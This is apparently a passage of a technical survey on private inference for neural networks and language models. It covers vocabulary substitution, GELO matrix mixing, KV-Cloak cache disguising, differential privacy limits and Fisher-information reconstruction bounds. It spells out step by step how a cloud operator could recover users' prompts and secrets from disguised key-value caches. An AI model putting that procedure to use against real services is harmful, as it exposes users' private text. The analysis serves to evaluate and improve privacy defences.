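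None of the seven attacks uses prompts the server already knows, although known text is the classic way to break a substitution cipher. Such a prompt reveals the substitute for each of its tokens, and the substitutes stay the same until the client prepares a new model. If an app sends the same published instructions with every request, the server may learn the substitutes for hundreds of common words. The server could also give one token to the public model and one to the transformed model, then sort each model's probabilities for the next token. The sorted lists should be similar if the two tokens correspond, because the secret vocabulary only reorders the probabilities. The added noise may blur this comparison.

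### Fresh mixing in trusted hardware

The designs above reuse a secret for many prompts, but GELO, from March 2026, draws a new one for each batch. It runs most of the model in trusted hardware, which the cloud operator shouldn't be able to read, and sends only the large matrix multiplications in the attention layers to an ordinary graphics processor. For a table of hidden states $H$ and public weights $W$, the trusted hardware draws a random invertible matrix $A$ and sends $AH$. The processor returns $AHW$, and the trusted hardware multiplies this by $A^{-1}$ to get $HW$.

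Suppose a batch has two tokens with hidden states (3,1,0) and (2,5,1), and $W$ adds up the three numbers in each. The trusted device might send the processor (8,7,1), which is twice the first hidden state plus the second, and (5,6,1), which is the sum of both. The processor returns 16 and 12. The trusted device then calculates 16 − 12 = 4 for the first token and 2 × 12 − 16 = 8 for the second, which are the correct sums.

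Belikov and Fedotov argue that the processor can't identify $H$, because infinitely many combinations of $A$ and $H$ give the same product. This is true for arbitrary numbers, but hidden states have a recognisable structure. In a Llama-2 layer, most of the variation was confined to about 123 of 4,096 dimensions. Programs for separating mixed signals, such as several voices in a recording, recovered some rows almost perfectly. GELO therefore adds random rows, which make up about 5% of each batch. When these rows had ten times the magnitude of real ones, even the best recoveries had a cosine similarity of less than 0.28 to the originals (1 would be a perfect match). A trained network also failed to undo the mixing when this padding was strong.

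Mixing barely changes the model's output. With 16-bit numbers, the most likely next token was the same with and without mixing at least 98.8% of the time. In a test of the multiplications alone, GELO was 20% to 33% slower for batches of up to 4,096 tokens and 50% slower for 8,192. In a prototype that ran a whole model, speed fell from 3,679 to 669 tokens per second, mostly because moving data between processors took time.

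Vocabulary matching could be adapted to GELO, but Belikov and Fedotov don't report testing it. Because $A$ is invertible, every hidden state in a batch is a weighted sum of the mixed rows. In the example, (3,1,0) is the first mixed row minus the second, while a wrong guess such as (3,1,2) isn't a weighted sum of the two. The operator could run candidate tokens through the public model and keep those whose hidden states pass this test. Neither a fresh $A$ for every batch nor a few extra random rows would prevent this. Rounding errors might, since wrong guesses can come close to passing. A reliable defence is to mix at least as many independent rows as there are numbers in each row, because any vector is then a weighted sum of them. For Llama-2 7B that means batches of at least 4,096 tokens, where GELO's overhead is already 33%.

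### Shuffled caches

Language models store two vectors for every token, called its key and value, so that they don't have to process the whole conversation again for each new token. Service providers often move these key-value caches to other machines or reuse them for several requests, and anyone who can read a cache may be able to recover the text. KV-Cloak disguises each block of $b$ tokens, usually 16, before storage. If $V$ is the table of value vectors, it stores

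$$C = SP(VM + A).$$

The secret matrix $M$ mixes the columns, $A$ adds a marker to one row, $P$ shuffles the rows, and the secret matrix $S$ mixes the shuffled rows. Only the shuffle is new for each block. KV-Cloak relies on the number of possible shuffles, $b!$, which is about $2 \times 10^{13}$ for a block of 16 tokens.

In November 2026, Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shuffling Fails*, got around these shuffles with a prompt that repeats a single token. All rows of $V$ are then identical, so shuffling them changes nothing, just as an all-black image stays black however its pixels are rearranged. Only the marker still moves, and it has $b$ possible positions. The attacker therefore sees at most 16 different versions of the block:

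1. The attacker submits the repeated token and collects disguised blocks until all 16 versions have appeared. This takes about 54 blocks on average. A prompt of 2,048 tokens was enough in all 100 trials, but one of 512 tokens never was.
2. Subtracting one version from another cancels everything except the marker. The differences reveal the marker and the columns of $S$.
3. The attacker knows the repeated token's value vector from the public model, and uses it to calculate $M$.
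4. To read another user's block, the attacker tries the 16 marker positions, reverses $S$ and $M$, and looks up each row in a list of value vectors for the whole vocabulary.

The attack recovered every token of 3,000 real user prompts on eleven models, but not the order of the tokens within a block. A language model used to reorder them placed only 29% correctly and got one prompt in 602 completely right, although the reconstructed texts were close to the originals in meaning. The attacker often doesn't need the order. Given the rest of a request and 100 candidates for a password, card number or similar secret, the attacker picked the right one 97.5% of the time.

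The attacker must be able to submit prompts and read their disguised caches, and the victim's cache must use the same $S$, $M$ and marker. A cloud operator with access to the stored caches could meet these conditions, but Yi and colleagues didn't measure how often real services reuse these secrets. The attack works only on the first layer's cache, where a value vector depends on a single token. KV-Cloak's developers have confirmed the vulnerability.

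Once the attacker has sorted the numbers in each row, repeated tokens also reduce the number of distinguishable row orders in PermLLM to $b$. Recovering prompts from PermLLM would need a separate method, and Yi and colleagues didn't go on to do this.

Changing KV-Cloak's secrets reduced recovery to 0.4%, but only until the attacker repeated the first three steps. Yi and colleagues recommend encrypting stored caches instead. Their system, VeilKV, took 103 to 555 milliseconds to protect a cache, depending on its length, while KV-Cloak took about 33. Encryption makes the stored copy unreadable without the key, but the cache has to be decrypted before the model can use it, so users must still trust whoever runs the model.

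## What does differential privacy guarantee for a single encoding?

Local differential privacy gives a guarantee against every attack, including ones nobody has invented yet, whereas the evidence for most of the schemes so far is that particular attacks failed. It requires the encodings of any two inputs to be nearly indistinguishable, however different the inputs are. An encoder achieves this by adding noise, and a single encoding usually needs so much that little information about the input remains.

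### The definition

A randomised encoder $M$ satisfies $\varepsilon$-local differential privacy if, for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$ and any set $S$ of possible encodings,

$$\Pr[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(x') \in S].$$

Suppose a phone holds the answer to a yes-or-no question. It sends the true answer with probability 73% and the opposite with probability 27%. One person's phone is then at most 73/27 ≈ 2.7 times as likely to send "yes" as another's. This ratio is about $e^1$, so $\varepsilon$ is about 1.

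An $\varepsilon$-differentially private encoding can change an attacker's odds between two possibilities by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, whatever the attacker knew before. If the attacker thought a patient had a 5% chance of some disease, an encoding with $\varepsilon = 1$ can raise this to at most 12.5%. With $\varepsilon = 10$, the limit is 99.9%.

Later computation on the encoding can't weaken the guarantee, but if the owner encodes the same input several times with fresh noise, the values of $\varepsilon$ add up. *Inference Privacy* (2024) proves both properties for a related definition. Ten encodings of one photograph at $\varepsilon = 1$ together guarantee only $\varepsilon = 10$, since the recipient can average out some of the noise.

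### How much noise it takes

A network's output can be arbitrarily large, so the owner first clips it by scaling any encoding longer than a chosen length $C$ down to that length. Any two clipped encodings are then at most $2C$ apart. The owner then adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each coordinate.

Gaussian noise can't satisfy the definition exactly, because very unlikely outputs can exceed any fixed ratio. It satisfies an approximate version, which adds a small number $\delta$ to the right-hand side of the inequality. The standard formula, for $\varepsilon$ below 1, is

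$$\sigma = \frac{2C\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

For an encoding of 512 numbers with $C = 1$, $\delta = 0.00001$ and $\varepsilon$ just below 1, the square root is about 4.84, so $\sigma$ is about 9.7. The noise vector's length is about $9.7 \times \sqrt{512}$, or 219, while the encoding's length is at most 1. An exact calculation allows a smaller $\sigma$, about 7.5, but the noise is still much larger than the encoding.

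### A ceiling on accuracy

Better-designed noise would help, but only up to a limit. Suppose an input belongs to one of $k$ equally likely classes, and let $a_j$ be the probability that a classifier answers $j$ when $j$ is correct. Under $\varepsilon$-local differential privacy, it must also answer $j$ with probability at least $e^{-\varepsilon}a_j$ when the input belongs to any other class. For an input of class $y$, the probabilities of all answers add up to 1, so

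$$a_y + e^{-\varepsilon}\sum_{j \ne y} a_j \le 1.$$

Adding up these inequalities for all $k$ classes and rearranging gives

$$\text{average accuracy} \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} + k - 1}.$$

The same limit applies to an attacker who tries to match an encoding to its original among $k$ equally likely candidates, because each candidate can count as a class.

| $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy, two classes | Accuracy, ten classes | Re-identification among 10,000 |
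|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 23% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 88% | 45% | 0.07% |
| 3 | 95% | 69% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 99% | 94% | 1.5% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 69% |

An accuracy of 95% requires $\varepsilon$ of at least 2.94 for two classes and 5.14 for ten. Allowing a $\delta$ of 0.00001 raises the maximum accuracy for a given $\varepsilon$ by less than 0.001 percentage points. The formula assumes that the classes are equally common. When they aren't, a classifier can be accurate without revealing anything, for example by always answering "no" about a rare disease.

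A phone could reach the ceiling by classifying the input itself and sending a randomised label, as in the yes-or-no example, but it would need an accurate classifier of its own. Adding noise to a general-purpose encoding gives much lower accuracy. With the Gaussian noise calculated above, the best classifier would be right only 54% of the time, even if all encodings in one class were identical and exactly opposite to those in the other.

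### Why training suffers less

*Posthoc privacy guarantees for collaborative inference with modified Propose-Test-Release* (Singh, Vepakomma and colleagues, 2023) points out that local differential privacy is usually used to collect data from many people. A company that wants to know how many users have a certain habit doesn't need any one answer to be reliable. But someone who sends a photograph of their face to get an age estimate needs an answer that depends on that photograph.

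Averaging $n$ independently noised encodings shrinks the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. In the 512-dimensional example, the noise in the average falls from 219 to about 1 for 48,000 records, and to 0.1 for 4.8 million. A developer with enough encodings can therefore learn what distinguishes one class from another. The classifier can be accurate on clean inputs, for example when a hospital runs it on its own scans. The ceiling still applies when the classifier runs on noisy encodings of new scans.

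If the hospital computes the average itself, it can add noise just once. One patient among 5,000 changes the average by at most $2/5{,}000$, so noise with a length of about 0.04 is enough, compared with 3.1 if it adds noise to each scan separately. This is why differentially private training on a whole dataset can work well when local differential privacy does not. But the hospital, or someone it trusts, has to do the training.

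### Measured accuracy

Singh and colleagues (*Supplementary Material*, 2023) tested local differential privacy on handwritten digits, adding noise either to the images or to eight-dimensional embeddings of them. The ceilings in the table come from the formula above.

| $\varepsilon$ | Ceiling | Noise on the image | Noise on the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 10% | 11% |
| 2 | 45% | 10% | 13% |
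| 5 | 94% | 10% | 19% |
| 7 | 99% | 30% | 31% |
| No noise | 100% | 99% | 91% |

Guessing the digit gives 10% accuracy. At $\varepsilon = 5$, the embedding's accuracy was far below the ceiling, probably because the noise has to hide everything the embedding could reveal, not only the digit.

Maeng and colleagues tested clipping and Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, splitting a network after its fourth block. They used Rényi differential privacy, which limits a kind of average of the probability ratio instead of its maximum. They chose the noise so that a theorem would guarantee a minimum reconstruction error for attackers whose guesses average to the true input. As the guaranteed error rose from 0.00001 to 0.01, accuracy fell from 64.6% to 33%. When they instead set the noise using Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the encoding responds to small changes in the input, accuracy fell only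 from 93.1% to 87.5% over the same range.

This comparison favours Fisher information, since differential privacy also prevents attackers from distinguishing inputs, which Maeng and colleagues weren't trying to do. But the privacy levels were weak even so. With $\delta = 0.00001$, their settings correspond to ordinary $\varepsilon$ values between about 18 and 9. (The printed formula for the noise gives its variance, not its standard deviation as stated. If the experiments used it as printed, these values would be somewhat different.)

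### DP-Image and the missing bound

Added noise has no known $\varepsilon$ unless there is a firm limit on how far apart two encodings can be. *DP-Image* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) turns a photograph of a face into 9,216 numbers, adds Laplace noise to each, and uses an image generator to produce a new face from the result. Its guarantee is $\varepsilon = \Delta/b$, where $b$ is the scale of the noise and $\Delta$ is the largest possible sum of the absolute coordinate differences between two encoded faces.

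They estimated $\Delta$ rather than deriving it, taking the largest distance among 1,000 faces, which was 17,995. Another pair could be further apart. Even with this figure, their noise scales of 0.25 to 1 give an $\varepsilon$ between about 18,000 and 72,000, which is too large for any meaningful privacy guarantee. An $\varepsilon$ of 1 would require a noise scale of 17,995, although the encoded values lie between about −20 and 20.

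At a scale of 1, face recognition programs judged most of the new faces to be different people. That may be useful for someone posting a photograph online, but this is again a test against particular attackers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose and say they don't need the noisy vectors to be completely indistinguishable.

When Yala and colleagues tested Syfer, they also ran DP-Image at several noise levels with their own autoencoder and tried adding noise directly to the pixels. For comparison, random guessing takes about 10,000 guesses to match a scan, and classifiers reached an AUC of 0.86 on the original scans.

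| Where the noise goes | Scale | Average guesswork | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 10 | 1.2 | 0.52 |
| Pixels | 30 | 68 | 0.50 |
| Autoencoder (DP-Image) | 1 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Autoencoder (DP-Image) | 5 | 1,379 | 0.53 |

Noise can destroy an encoding's usefulness well before it provides privacy. Pixel noise with a scale of 10 made diagnosis nearly impossible, but the attacker still found a match almost immediately. The attacker has the originals and can combine weak evidence from all 4,096 pixels, while a diagnosis may depend on a faint detail.

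### DP-InstaHide

Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *DP-InstaHide*, replaced InstaHide's sign flips with Laplace noise. Their encoder averages $k$ images with equal weights and adds noise of scale $\sigma$ to every pixel. They prove that publishing $T$ such blends of $n$ images is differentially private with

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{T}{k\sigma},$$

provided that any two images differ by at most 1 in total over all pixels. This is a guarantee for the whole published dataset. It limits how much anyone can learn about whether a particular image was included, and says less about how well a single blend hides its ingredients.

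Borgnia and colleagues conclude that blending makes the guarantee at least $k$ times stronger. Each image's weight in a blend is only $1/k$, so less noise can hide it, but each image also appears in about $k$ times as many blends. Their more exact formula accounts for both effects. For 50,000 blends of 50,000 images with $\sigma = 0.5$, it gives an $\varepsilon$ of 6.4 without blending and 2.6 with $k = 4$. The figure without blending is high because the encoder picks images at random and may pick the same one several times. An owner who adds the same noise to each image once, without blending, gets $\varepsilon = 1/\sigma = 2$. With as many blends as images, the formula never gives a lower $\varepsilon$ than that.

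Real images differ by far more than 1. Two colour images of 32×32 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, can differ by 3,072 in total. At a noise level of 16/255, one of the stronger levels in the experiments, the formula gives an $\varepsilon$ of at least 49,000. The experiments tested whether blending and noise stop an attacker from corrupting a model by planting manipulated training images. At this noise level, combined with another way of varying the training images, they stopped the attack completely, which is good evidence for the defence against planted images but not for privacy.

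### Protecting only nearby inputs

Metric differential privacy relaxes the requirement that all inputs look alike. Given a distance $d$ between inputs, it requires

$$\Pr[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\eta\, d(x,x')}\, \Pr[M(x') \in S].$$

Suppose a phone reports a noisy location to find nearby restaurants, with $\eta = 1$ per kilometre. For two places one kilometre apart, the probabilities of producing any given report differ by at most a factor of 2.7. For places ten kilometres apart, the factor can be 22,000. The server can learn which part of the city the user is in but not which street. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) adopts this definition for text embeddings because ordinary local differential privacy often makes them much less useful.

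*Split-and-Denoise* (Mai, Yan and colleagues, 2023) applies it to language models. The client looks up the embedding of each token, adds noise, shortens any vector that is now too long, and sends the results. The server computes an embedding of the whole text and returns it. The client then corrects it with a denoising network, which the server trained on public text. The paper reports useful results even for $\eta \le 0.01$, and an average improvement of over 10% on earlier methods with the same privacy setting.

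The average length of the noise is the number of dimensions divided by $\eta$. For an embedding of 768 numbers and $\eta = 0.01$, that is 76,800. If the embeddings are only a few units long, the server receives almost pure noise. This keeps the text private, but the server's reply can contain hardly any information about it. The client's denoising network, however, receives both the noisy embeddings and the noise, and can recover the original text by subtracting one from the other. Most of the accuracy at such settings must therefore come from the client's network.

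The guarantee also weakens as the text gets longer, because the exponents for individual tokens add up. If two prompts differ in 50 tokens, the limit on how well the server can tell them apart is the product of 50 factors, one for each token.

### What counts as nearby?

The choice of distance determines what the guarantee protects. Pixel distance works poorly for photographs because moving a picture sideways by one pixel can change thousands of values, while a small tumour may change only a few. Singh and colleagues therefore measure distance in a learned embedding, where similar-looking images should be close together. Their guarantee covers every pair of images within a distance $R$ of each other in that embedding.

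They chose $R$ by looking at sample images, using 0.5 for digits, 0.2 for clothing and 0.1 for faces. A larger $R$ gives more protection, but an $R$ large enough to include images with different labels also hides what the classifier needs. The effect of $R$ varied a lot between datasets. At $\varepsilon = 1$, increasing $R$ from 0.1 to 1 reduced the structural similarity of reconstructed digits from 0.56 to 0.18, but that of faces only from 0.48 to 0.42.

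Hwang and colleagues object that distances in a learned space often have no clear meaning, which makes the privacy largely empirical again. This criticism is fair because, although the inequality holds for every attacker, whether it protects a particular secret depends on how the embedding network arranges its inputs. In a text embedding, "benign" and "malignant" may be close together because they occur in similar sentences. The noise would then hide the difference, which protects privacy but makes the encoding useless for a medical assistant. If the network places them far apart, the server can tell which word the user wrote.

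### Bounding a network's sensitivity

If the encoder adds noise to a network's output, the owner must also know the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. Clipping isn't enough, because the network could still send two very similar inputs to opposite ends of the allowed range.

Hwang and colleagues note that calculating this constant exactly is NP-hard. Multiplying the largest stretch of each layer gives a simple upper bound. For example, five layers that can each double a distance can together stretch it by a factor of at most 32. But one layer may shrink the directions that another stretches, so the true constant may be far smaller, and an owner who uses the bound may add much more noise than necessary. *Power Mechanism* (2025) instead trains the embedding network to satisfy a metric guarantee, using an estimate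 of how the input data are distributed.

Singh and colleagues work with networks that have already been trained, and calculate the Lipschitz constant only in the neighbourhood of the user's input. Adding noise in proportion to this local value would be unsafe, because the amount of noise could itself reveal something about the input. They therefore adapt a method called Propose-Test-Release:

1. The client proposes a limit on the local Lipschitz constant, based on the training data.
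2. It searches for the largest neighbourhood of the input in which the limit holds, and halves its radius.
3. It adds noise to this radius and refuses to send anything if the result is too small.
4. Otherwise, it adds noise in proportion to the proposed limit and sends the encoding.

At a nominal $\varepsilon$ of 1, 2 and 5, the most accurate version classified 51%, 75% and 89% of digits correctly. Steps 3 and 4 each use the nominal $\varepsilon$ once, so the theorem guarantees privacy only at twice that value, or 2, 4 and 10. The 51% accuracy is above the 45% maximum for local differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 2$, which is possible because images of different digits can be further apart than $R$. The experiments used $\delta = 0.05$, for which the theorem allows a failure probability of 2.5%, much higher than the usual 0.001%.

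The calculation took about 2 seconds for a digit and 3.5 seconds for a face on an ordinary processor. It only works for networks with ReLU layers, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The experiments kept this manageable by first reducing each image to eight or ten numbers. In these experiments, adversarial training made the networks less sensitive to small changes in the input, so the same guarantee required less noise. This may explain why adversarial training helps against reconstruction.

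### Are strong privacy and usefulness incompatible?

Hwang and colleagues claim that strong differential privacy rules out useful encodings. At $\varepsilon = 1$, this holds for nearly any purpose, because no classifier using the encodings can exceed 73% accuracy on two equally common classes. Singh and colleagues also call combining strong differential privacy with usefulness "impossible" for predictions about a single input.

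The claim is too strong for a single known task. At $\varepsilon = 3$, a yes-or-no prediction can be 95% accurate, while an attacker can pick the right person from 10,000 equally likely candidates at most 0.2% of the time. This guarantee is real but moderate, because an attacker who is 5% sure of something about a patient can still become 51% sure. But the owner needs an encoder that sends little more than the answer.

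The claim is correct for an encoder that must support many tasks. Suppose classifiers use the encoding to answer 100 independent yes-or-no questions about each input with 95% accuracy. They then make at most 10 mistakes on more than half of all inputs. Someone guessing without the encoding would do this well with probability about $1.5 \times 10^{-17}$, and the encoding can raise that probability by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. So $\varepsilon$ must be at least 38, and at that level the guarantee would not rule out an attacker picking one person out of the world's population with near certainty.

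## Can the error of every reconstruction attack be bounded?

Differential privacy makes inputs hard to tell apart, which usually makes a general-purpose encoding useless. A weaker goal is to let the server tell inputs apart but prevent it from reconstructing them accurately. Several theorems give a lower bound on the average error of any attacker, even one with unlimited computing power. The bound depends on what the attacker already knows about the inputs, which is hard to measure for real data.

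### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how much an encoding changes when the input changes slightly, relative to the encoder's noise. Suppose a phone multiplies its owner's weight in kilograms by 2, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 60, and sends the result. One extra kilogram raises the result by 2, so the Fisher information is $2^2/60^2 = 1/900$.

Most encoders have many inputs and outputs. If the encoder computes $f(x)$ and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each output, the Fisher information is a matrix:

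$$I(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\, J(x)^{\top} J(x)$$

Here $J(x)$ is the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes per unit change in each input. It exists only if the network is smooth, so Maeng and colleagues replace ReLU and max pooling with smooth alternatives. They summarise the Fisher information matrix $I(x)$ as the diagonal Fisher information leakage, $\mathrm{dFIL}(x) = \mathrm{Tr}(I(x))/d$, which is the average information per number in an input of $d$ numbers.

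The Cramér-Rao bound, a classical theorem in statistics, turns this into a minimum error for unbiased attackers, whose guesses average out to the true input over the encoder's noise:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\hat{x} - x\|^2/d\right] \ge \frac{1}{\mathrm{dFIL}(x)}$$

For the phone, the minimum squared error is 900. The server can achieve it by halving the number it receives, which gives the true weight plus noise with a standard deviation of 30.

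### An attacker who guesses the average

Suppose the phone's users weigh 75 kilograms on average, with a standard deviation of 15. An attacker who ignores the phone and always guesses 75 has an average squared error of 225, a quarter of the supposed minimum. The Cramér-Rao bound doesn't apply because this guess is biased. Most practical attacks are biased too, since smoothness terms and trained networks pull reconstructions towards typical images.

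Maeng and colleagues therefore use the van Trees inequality, which adds the attacker's prior to the information in the encoding:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\hat{x} - x\|^2/d\right] \ge \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{dFIL}(x)] + \mathrm{Tr}(S)/d}, \qquad S = \mathbb{E}\left[s(x)\,s(x)^{\top}\right]$$

The score $s(x)$ is the gradient of the logarithm of the prior's probability density. It is large where small changes make an input much more or less likely, so a large $S$ means the attacker can already guess a lot. For a normal distribution, $S$ is 1 divided by the variance.

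If the users' weights are normally distributed, the bound for the phone is $1/(1/900 + 1/225) = 180$. The best attacker achieves exactly this bound by counting the population average four times as much as the phone's report. If the report suggests 110 kilograms, the attacker guesses 82. The attacker's typical error is 13.4 kilograms, compared with 15 for someone who never sees the report.

The bound applies to the error averaged over people as well as noise. It cannot hold for each person individually, because an attacker who always guesses 82 kilograms is exactly right about everyone who weighs that much.

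### When the estimated prior is wrong

Maeng and colleagues first tested the new bound on artificial data whose prior they knew exactly. The inputs were 784 independent Gaussian numbers with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the encoder projected them to 10,000 numbers and added noise. The error of an unbiased attack matched the Cramér-Rao bound. An attack that used the prior had an error below that bound but not below the new one. As the noise increased, this attack's error levelled off at 0.0025, the variance of the data.

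Nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs, so $S$ has to come from a trained model. Photographs also occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, and the probability density changes abruptly at the edges of that part. Maeng and colleagues smoothed the density by adding Gaussian noise to their images before encoding. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the bound held on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With 0.01, it failed on CIFAR-10 at a $1/\mathrm{dFIL}$ of about 0.001, where an attack had a lower error than the bound allowed, probably because the model underestimated how much the attacker could know in advance. Maeng and colleagues suggest treating such a bound as a guideline.

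Smoothing also weakens the guarantee, because the bound applies to the error in reconstructing the smoothed image, including its added noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, an attacker who perfectly recovers the original image still has a mean squared error of 0.0625 against the smoothed image. A lower bound of less than 0.0625 therefore doesn't rule out complete recovery of the original image.

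### Accuracy in split inference and training

An owner can choose a target dFIL and calculate the noise needed to reach it. Maeng and colleagues did this for split inference with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Adding noise alone greatly reduced accuracy, so they also trained the network with similar noise, added a layer that compresses the encoding, and used a training objective that rewarded encodings with a strong signal relative to the noise they would need.

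| Split | Plain noise, 1/dFIL = 10 | With the changes, 1/dFIL = 10 | With the changes, 1/dFIL = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10.70% | 74.44% | 57.97% |
| Middle | 22.11% | 91.35% | 84.27% |
| Late | 78.48% | 92.35% | 87.58% |

The unprotected network was 92.70% accurate, so a late split at a $1/\mathrm{dFIL}$ of 10 reduced accuracy very little. A film recommender lost no accuracy at this setting. The changes didn't always help. With plain noise at a late split, a language model that judged whether a text was positive or negative was 90.25% accurate, and the changes reduced this to 83.03%.

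An attacker can have a squared error below 10 even when $1/\mathrm{dFIL}$ is 10. If pixels range from 0 to 1, always guessing mid-grey gives an error of at most 0.25. If the owner rescales pixels to a variance of 1, as is common, guessing the average gives an error of 1. In that case the prior contributes Fisher information of at least 1 per pixel value and the encoding only 0.1, so the encoding lowers the bound by at most 9%.

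A low dFIL can still allow precise leaks because it is an average over all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. With a dFIL of 0.1, the total information can reach 307. An encoder could concentrate it in three directions (weighted combinations of pixels) with about 100 in each, and the server could then measure each one to within about 0.1.

Repeated use also weakens the guarantee, because the information from encodings with independent noise adds up. Ten encodings of the same input, each with a $1/\mathrm{dFIL}$ of 10, amount to one encoding with a $1/\mathrm{dFIL}$ of 1. In a text example with an early split, Maeng and colleagues reconstructed only nonsense at 10, but at 1 they recovered "charming" and "often affecting journey" from a one-line film review. The formula for $I(x)$ also assumes the same noise level for every input, so it omits what the noise level reveals if the owner adjusts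 it for each input.

The same method can protect published training data. Maeng and colleagues froze the first layers of a pretrained ResNet-18, used them to encode the CIFAR-10 training set, and trained the remaining layers on the encodings:

| Images used to pretrain the encoder | 1/dFIL = 10 | 1/dFIL = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 80.16% | 70.27% |
| A separate fifth of CIFAR-10 | 81.99% | 78.65% |

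They ran no separate attacks on these encodings, expecting the results to resemble those for split inference.

### Counting every direction

*Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information* (2022) proposed dFIL for split inference, but gave only the bound for unbiased attackers. It argued that inputs that are harder for unbiased attackers to reconstruct are harder for all attackers. That argument is reasonable when an owner adds more noise to one encoder, but dFIL can mislead an owner who is comparing two encoders.

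Suppose an input has two independent parts, each normally distributed with variance 1. One encoder has a Fisher information of 100 about the first part and 1 about the second. Its total is 101 and the prior's is 2, so the bound of Maeng and colleagues is $2/(101 + 2) = 0.019$. But the attacker can't use precise knowledge of the first part to work out the second. In August 2026, Hwang and colleagues published a bound that treats each direction separately:

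$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\hat{x} - x\|^2/d\right] \ge \frac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left(\left(\mathbb{E}[I(x)] + S\right)^{-1}\right)$$

For this encoder it gives

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{100+1} + \frac{1}{1+1}\right) = 0.255,$$

where guessing without the encoding gives 1. If the encoder is linear, the best attacker achieves exactly 0.255. The old bound was 13 times too low.

| Information about the two parts | dFIL | Old bound | New bound |
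|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 1 | 50.5 | 0.019 | 0.255 |
| 10 and 10 | 10 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Measured by dFIL, the second encoder leaks a fifth as much as the first, but an attacker can reconstruct its inputs more accurately overall. Still, the first encoder reveals the first part of the input almost exactly, so its higher average error doesn't protect the patient if that part is the secret. The two bounds agree when the encoder and the prior are the same in all directions, and otherwise the new one is higher.

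*Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis* (Deng, Lu and Duan, 2025) combines the directions through the determinant of the Fisher matrix. For unbiased attackers, this replaces the average information with the geometric mean, which is 10 for the first encoder and gives a minimum error of 0.1. The paper defines leakage as the attacker's certainty, meaning how little the reconstruction varies for a given input. By this definition, an attacker who ignores the encoding and always guesses the average causes infinite leakage, so the measure makes sense only with the paper's assumption that attackers are unbiased. *InfoDecom* (2025) trains the client's layers to suppress information that the task doesn't need, then uses this measure to set the noise for split inference.

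### Encoders without noise

Many proposed encoders add no noise, which makes their Fisher information infinite in every direction they keep. Hwang and colleagues showed that the directions an encoder discards can still guarantee an error. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span everything the encoder ignores, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\hat{x} - x\|^2/d\right] \ge \frac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left(\left(U^{\top} S\, U\right)^{-1}\right).$$

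The device that sends only the sum of a patient's age and weight discards one direction, the difference between them. If age and weight are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 15, the bound is $225/2 = 112.5$, so the server's typical error is at least 10.6 years or kilograms. Discarding a direction that the attacker can already guess gives much less protection.

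Under the theorem, a direction counts as discarded only if the encoder ignores it for every input, but some encoders lose information in other ways. Suppose an encoder sends the square of a normally distributed number with mean 0 and variance 1. The server learns the number's size but not its sign. It minimizes its expected squared error by guessing 0, which gives an average error of 1, the same as if it had never seen the encoding. The noise-free bound is still zero, because the square changes with the number. The squared error is misleading here too, since it suggests the server learned nothing.

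An estimate from sampled images rarely shows that a trained network ignores a direction completely. Hwang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as discarded if its squared response is less than a chosen fraction of the largest. A threshold of zero was always safe but gave loose bounds, while 0.01 gave bounds that actual attacks beat. They chose 0.0001, which gave the tightest bounds that no attack in their tests broke. But without noise, an attacker can in principle amplify even a very weak response, so a bound calculated this way is no longer proven to hold against every attack.

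### Perceptual similarity

Hwang and colleagues also extended their bounds beyond pixel error, to measures that pass both images through a function $\Psi$ and compare the results. One is LPIPS, which compares two images by their features in a trained image network. For an encoder without noise,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\Psi(\hat{x}) - \Psi(x)\|^2\right] \ge \frac{\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\|J_\Psi P\|_F^2\right]\right)^2}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|\Delta_P \Psi + J_\Psi P\, s(x)\|^2\right]}.$$

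The matrix $P$ keeps only the directions that the encoder discards, and $J_\Psi P$ measures how strongly $\Psi$ changes along them ($\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries). $\Delta_P \Psi$ measures the curvature of $\Psi$ in those directions. The bound is high if the encoder discards the information that the similarity measure depends on, unless the prior already reveals it. A second version of the bound covers encoders with noise.

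### Where the new bounds are tight

The bounds held in all the main tests, but attacks came closer to them in some tests than in others. For Gaussian data and linear encoders, the best attack's error equalled the new pixel-error bound. For random linear encoders on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the bound was reasonably tight and rose sharply once the encoding had fewer numbers than the image. The older bound was tight only for noisy encodings with many more numbers than the image.

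For neural networks, the new bound was usually fairly tight at early splits and loose at middle and late ones, especially after training. Either the theory doesn't account for some of the protection deeper layers provide, or the attacks were too weak. The second explanation is plausible because Hwang and colleagues attacked these encoders only by searching for an image whose encoding matched. On linear encoders with small outputs, a trained inverse network had done better than this search, but training one for every deep encoder would have taken too long. The LPIPS bounds also held but were looser, and they hardly changed as the encoding shrank below the size of the image.

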